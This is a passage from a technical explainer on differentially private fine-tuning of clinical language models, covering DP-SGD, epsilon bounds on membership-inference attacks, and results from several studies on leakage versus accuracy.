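3. Fine-tune ordinary BERT models of several sizes, repeating each run with different random splits of the patients. If the leak rises steadily with size, and DistilBERT falls where its size predicts, size is enough to explain its rank.

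Each experiment should include an attack calibrated against the base model that was fine-tuned. The uncalibrated loss attack missed most of the leakage from ClinicalBERT, so a low score on DistilBERT could mean either that the model memorised little or that the attack was weak.

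## Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the training procedure that limits how much any attacker could learn from the model about one training example. Anyone who trains a model this way can state that limit in advance. More dropout, larger batches and frozen layers usually make a fine-tuned model leak less, but they don't limit what a better attack could find.

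### Epsilon and delta

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Training is partly random, so each set could produce many different models. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

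Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome. With ε = 1, a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding this limit, such as one in a million.

The definition limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain record as a member. The two probabilities are then the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 1 limits the attacker to identifying about 2.7% of members. Because the definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, the attacker's advantage (TPR − FPR) is at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) if δ is negligible. This bound is 11 percentage points at ε = 0.22, 46 at ε = 1 and 99.9 at ε = 8. Large values of ε therefore guarantee almost no protection, although real attacks often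 fall far short of the bound.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual way to meet the condition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every parameter's total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise level.
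4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
5. After each step, add to a running total of the privacy spent. The total depends on σ, δ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a batch has two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (0.7, −1.1), the total becomes (1.6, 0.1), and dividing by the batch size of two gives (0.8, 0.05) for the update. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise obscures the remaining influence.

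The noise is a particular problem for large models. With σ = 1 and BERT's 110 million parameters, the noise has a length of about 10,500, while the sum of 32 gradients, each clipped to length 1, has a length of at most 32. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, but its size relative to the gradients is why private training works better with large batches and few trainable parameters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes very large batches as essential for training useful language models with differential privacy.

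### Why the guarantee covers white-box attackers

The inequality applies to the trained weights themselves, and S can be any set of weights. An attacker who computes losses, attention weights, gradients or an inverse Hessian is sorting possible model weights into those that suggest membership and those that don't. The weights that suggest membership form a set S, so the same limit applies to all these attacks. It also holds for an attacker who knows every other training record.

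The accounting assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. An attacker who has only the finished model has less information, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, note that the real ε for that model may be lower than the stated one. In federated learning, the hospital must add the noise before it sends its gradients, or the server will receive them unprotected.

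A shared ceiling does not make black-box and white-box attacks equally strong. Below it, the attacker with the weights may still do better.

### The 2021 noise experiments

Jagannatha and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the MIMIC-III notes using DP-SGD at seven noise levels, the lowest of which, 10⁻²⁰, is effectively no noise. They set the clipping norm C to 1 and δ to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the highest advantage, in points, that the black-box loss attack and the white-box attention attack each reached over three epochs.

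| Noise level σ | GPT-2: loss | GPT-2: attention | BERT: loss | BERT: attention | DistilBERT: loss | DistilBERT: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
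| Practically none | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Three of the entries are probably misprints. The loss attack's 9 points on BERT at noise 2 contradict the researchers' statement that the black-box attack always leaked less than the attention attack, and it leaked only 0.2 points at half the noise. The attention attack's 9 points on DistilBERT at noise 0.1 contradict their description of its leakage as negligible, as do the 5 points at noise 1. All three entries have an exponent of −2 in scientific notation. With an exponent of −3 they would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 points, which would fit both the text and the neighbouring entries.

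In the other entries, the white-box attacks did slightly but consistently better. On GPT-2 the attention attack led by 1.4 points at noise 1 and by 1.0 with practically no noise. Some of this lead may not come from memorisation. The attention attack trains a classifier on labelled texts, and if texts from the same patient were in both its training and test data, the classifier could learn to recognise patients' habitual phrases. Running the attack on the public BERT, which was not trained on the notes, would have measured that effect.

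### The cost in accuracy

In Jagannatha and colleagues' experiments with BERT, no setting with a meaningful privacy guarantee both reduced the leak and made the model better at clinical text, although they conclude that private training can do both. The table gives the loss on test patients' notes and the accuracy on MedNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one clinical statement follows from another.

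| Training | ε after epoch 1 | Loss, epoch 1 | Loss, epoch 2 | MedNLI accuracy, epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public BERT, no clinical training | none spent | 3.49 | – | 77.6% |
| Noise 2 | 0.223 | 6.15 | 7.02 | 79.6% |
| Noise 1 | 0.626 | 5.65 | 6.76 | 79.3% |
| Noise 0.1 | 403 | 3.82 | 4.86 | 80.6% |
| Noise 0.01 | very large | 2.00 | 2.33 | 79.3% |
| Noise 0.001 | very large | 1.18 | 1.23 | 79.0% |
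| Practically no noise | no useful limit | 0.75 | 0.76 | 78.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no limit | 0.60 | 0.57 | 79.2% |

Epsilon was below 1 only at noise 1 and 2, where fine-tuning made BERT much worse at predicting clinical text, and a second epoch made it worse still. Even at noise 0.1, where ε was 403, the loss was higher than the public model's. The loss improved on the public model's only at noise of 0.01 or less, which is too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The attention attack on BERT showed leakage of 1.1 and 1.7 points at noise 0.01 and 0.001, although the paper's text reports less than 1 point for every attack at those levels.

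Every private model beat the public BERT on MedNLI, but the scores show no trend with the amount of privacy noise, and a test of 1,421 items has a standard error of about 1 point. The researchers trained each model with eight random seeds and averaged the best three results, which raises the scores, while the figure for public BERT came from another study. Putting the public BERT through the same procedure would show whether the private clinical training helped.

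The stated ε also covers a single passage of text rather than all of a patient's passages. Jagannatha and colleagues therefore capped each patient at 50 passages and cited the rule for groups, under which k related records have a privacy guarantee of kε and k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. At noise 2, an average MIMIC-III patient with about 30 passages has an ε of 6.7 and a δ of 2%. For a patient with 50 passages, ε is 11 and δ is 2.8. Since δ is a failure probability, a value above 1 means the rule gives that patient no guarantee, though a tighter calculation might.

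### Why the leak fell with almost no noise

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient attack reached up to 7 points on GPT-2. In the private runs, it apparently reached only about 2 points, and the attention attack reached 1.8 with practically no noise, so noise can't explain the drop.

The private runs also clipped gradients, used at most 50 passages per patient and lasted three epochs instead of four. Clipping particularly weakens the influence of unusual texts, which tend to have large gradients, and the cap removes much of the text of the patients with the longest records. BERT's loss was 0.75 in the private run and 0.60 in the ordinary one, which suggests that the private models also fitted the notes less closely. The experiment changed all three settings at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

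Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in BERT and GPT-2 classifiers with only their top layers trained. A GPT-2 classifier deliberately overfitted to short sentences leaked 8.1 points to a black-box attack. With noise of 0.024 (an ε of about a million), it leaked 1.5 points. Overfitting also fell, with the gap between training and test performance shrinking from 15.8 points to 2.3.

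Attacks on shared gradients still worked with more noise than membership attacks did. When Faustini and colleagues ran LAMP on BERT's gradients for such sentences, its score for matching word sequences was 61% without noise, 51% at ε = 1,000,000, 14% at ε = 10,000 and 0.3% at ε = 100. A hospital that tested only for membership attacks could therefore add too little noise to protect its text when it shares gradients during training. DP-SGD adds noise to the whole gradient, whereas *AEGIS* hides only selected parts of it.

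### Differential privacy compared with simpler defences

Ran and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-2 7B fine-tuned with LoRA. Their attacks included white-box ones that use gradients or perturb the weights. The table gives the validation loss and the best attack's AUC under differential privacy.

| Training | AG News: loss | AG News: AUC | OAsst: loss | OAsst: AUC | MedQA: loss | MedQA: AUC |
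|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.098 | 0.765 | 1.041 | 0.721 | 0.950 | 0.775 |
| ε = 10 | 1.223 | 0.539 | 1.080 | 0.525 | 1.090 | 0.527 |
| ε = 1 | 1.256 | 0.527 | 1.093 | 0.520 | 1.134 | 0.515 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.969 | 0.531 | 1.255 | 0.510 | 1.473 | 0.516 |

With 512 members and 512 non-members, the best of many attacks that guess at random would often score about 0.53, so most of these results are what guessing would produce. Reducing ε from 10 to 0.1 gave no clear extra protection and made the models much worse. Private training took 7 to 31 times as long as non-private training, and Ran and colleagues consider it impractical for real use.

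Weight decay did not help, even at the highest rate tested. Dropout of 95% reduced leakage with little loss of quality, while 99% cut the best attack AUC on OAsst to 0.543 but harmed the model. Leaving LoRA's up matrices and the similar "gate" matrices in Llama's feed-forward blocks untrained lowered the best AUC to between 0.620 and 0.654. This barely affected predictions on news and conversations but moderately worsened them on medical exam questions. Dropout and selective training take little compute, but attackers still did clearly better than chance, and neither method guarantees protection against a stronger attack.

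### Private BERT and GPT-2 models since 2025

The clearest recent result for GPT-2, from *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026), is more encouraging than the 2021 one. Jawad, Xiao and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 on 15,000 clinical notes for three epochs. Their attack needs token probabilities from both the fine-tuned and base models. It counts how many of a note's least likely tokens the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model does. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

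| Training | Attack AUC | Perplexity, members | Perplexity, non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | – | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.820 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| ε = 6.37 | 0.509 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| ε = 2.84 | 0.502 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| ε = 0.79 | 0.509 | 30.4 | 30.5 |
| ε = 0.22 | 0.502 | 33.1 | 33.2 |

Measured by loss on new notes, the model with ε = 6.37 kept about 45% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and the model with ε = 0.22 kept about 31%. BERT in the 2021 study got worse at a similar ε, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. As in the 2021 study, the ordinary run had no per-example clipping, so the effect of noise can't be separated from the effect of clipping. None of the attacks on the private models used attention weights or gradients.

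Results for BERT are worse. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, fine-tuned three masked language models on a small set of hospital discharge summaries with an ε of 8. The models predicted only about 2% of the identifying words in the summaries, such as names and terms found in just one patient's notes. But BERT base filled in only about 20% of masked words correctly, DistilRoBERTa about 40% and RoBERTa Large about 50%, compared with 83% for RoBERTa Large with ordinary training. The researchers prefer to train normally but never mask identifying words, so the model isn't trained to predict them. This method kept accuracy high, and the model predicted only about 1% of the identifying words, but it has no formal privacy guarantee.

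Training a student model on a private teacher's outputs may lose less accuracy than applying DP-SGD directly. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared ways to train one-billion-parameter models to assign diagnosis codes. At ε of 4 and 6, distillation from a private teacher outperformed direct DP-SGD and recovered up to 63% of the non-private performance, with a membership AUC of about 0.5.

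An AUC far below 0.5 does not indicate extra privacy, because an attacker can reverse the guesses. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.36 to 0.37 for eight private training methods on GPT-2 at ε = 0.5. Reversing the guesses would give about 0.64, slightly more than the 0.62 that ε = 0.5 allows when δ is negligible, so the members and non-members probably differed in some way unrelated to training.

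### What the same epsilon can hide

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 33,000 Enron emails with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε the same. They kept only models that predicted new emails nearly as well as the best one. To measure memorisation of secrets such as phone numbers, they divided the length of each secret by the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce it.

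Models with the same ε memorised the secrets to very different degrees, and the differences grew with model size and with ε. Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorisation, and the learning rate had the largest effect. These changes also tend to improve predictions, so a developer who tunes for quality at a fixed ε may choose a model that leaks more. But if the total number of examples processed stays the same, larger batches with fewer steps leak less.

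These findings are consistent with the guarantee, which limits what the model reveals about the presence of one email. A phone number in an email signature can appear in many emails. A regulator who found one model safe in tests at ε = 4 could not assume that every other model with an ε of 4 or less was safe.

The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned with ε at 2, 4 and 8. At all three settings, an attacker could match the hidden states of each of 1,500 new text openings to the right text. A hospital that sends hidden states of new notes to an outside service would need to protect them separately.
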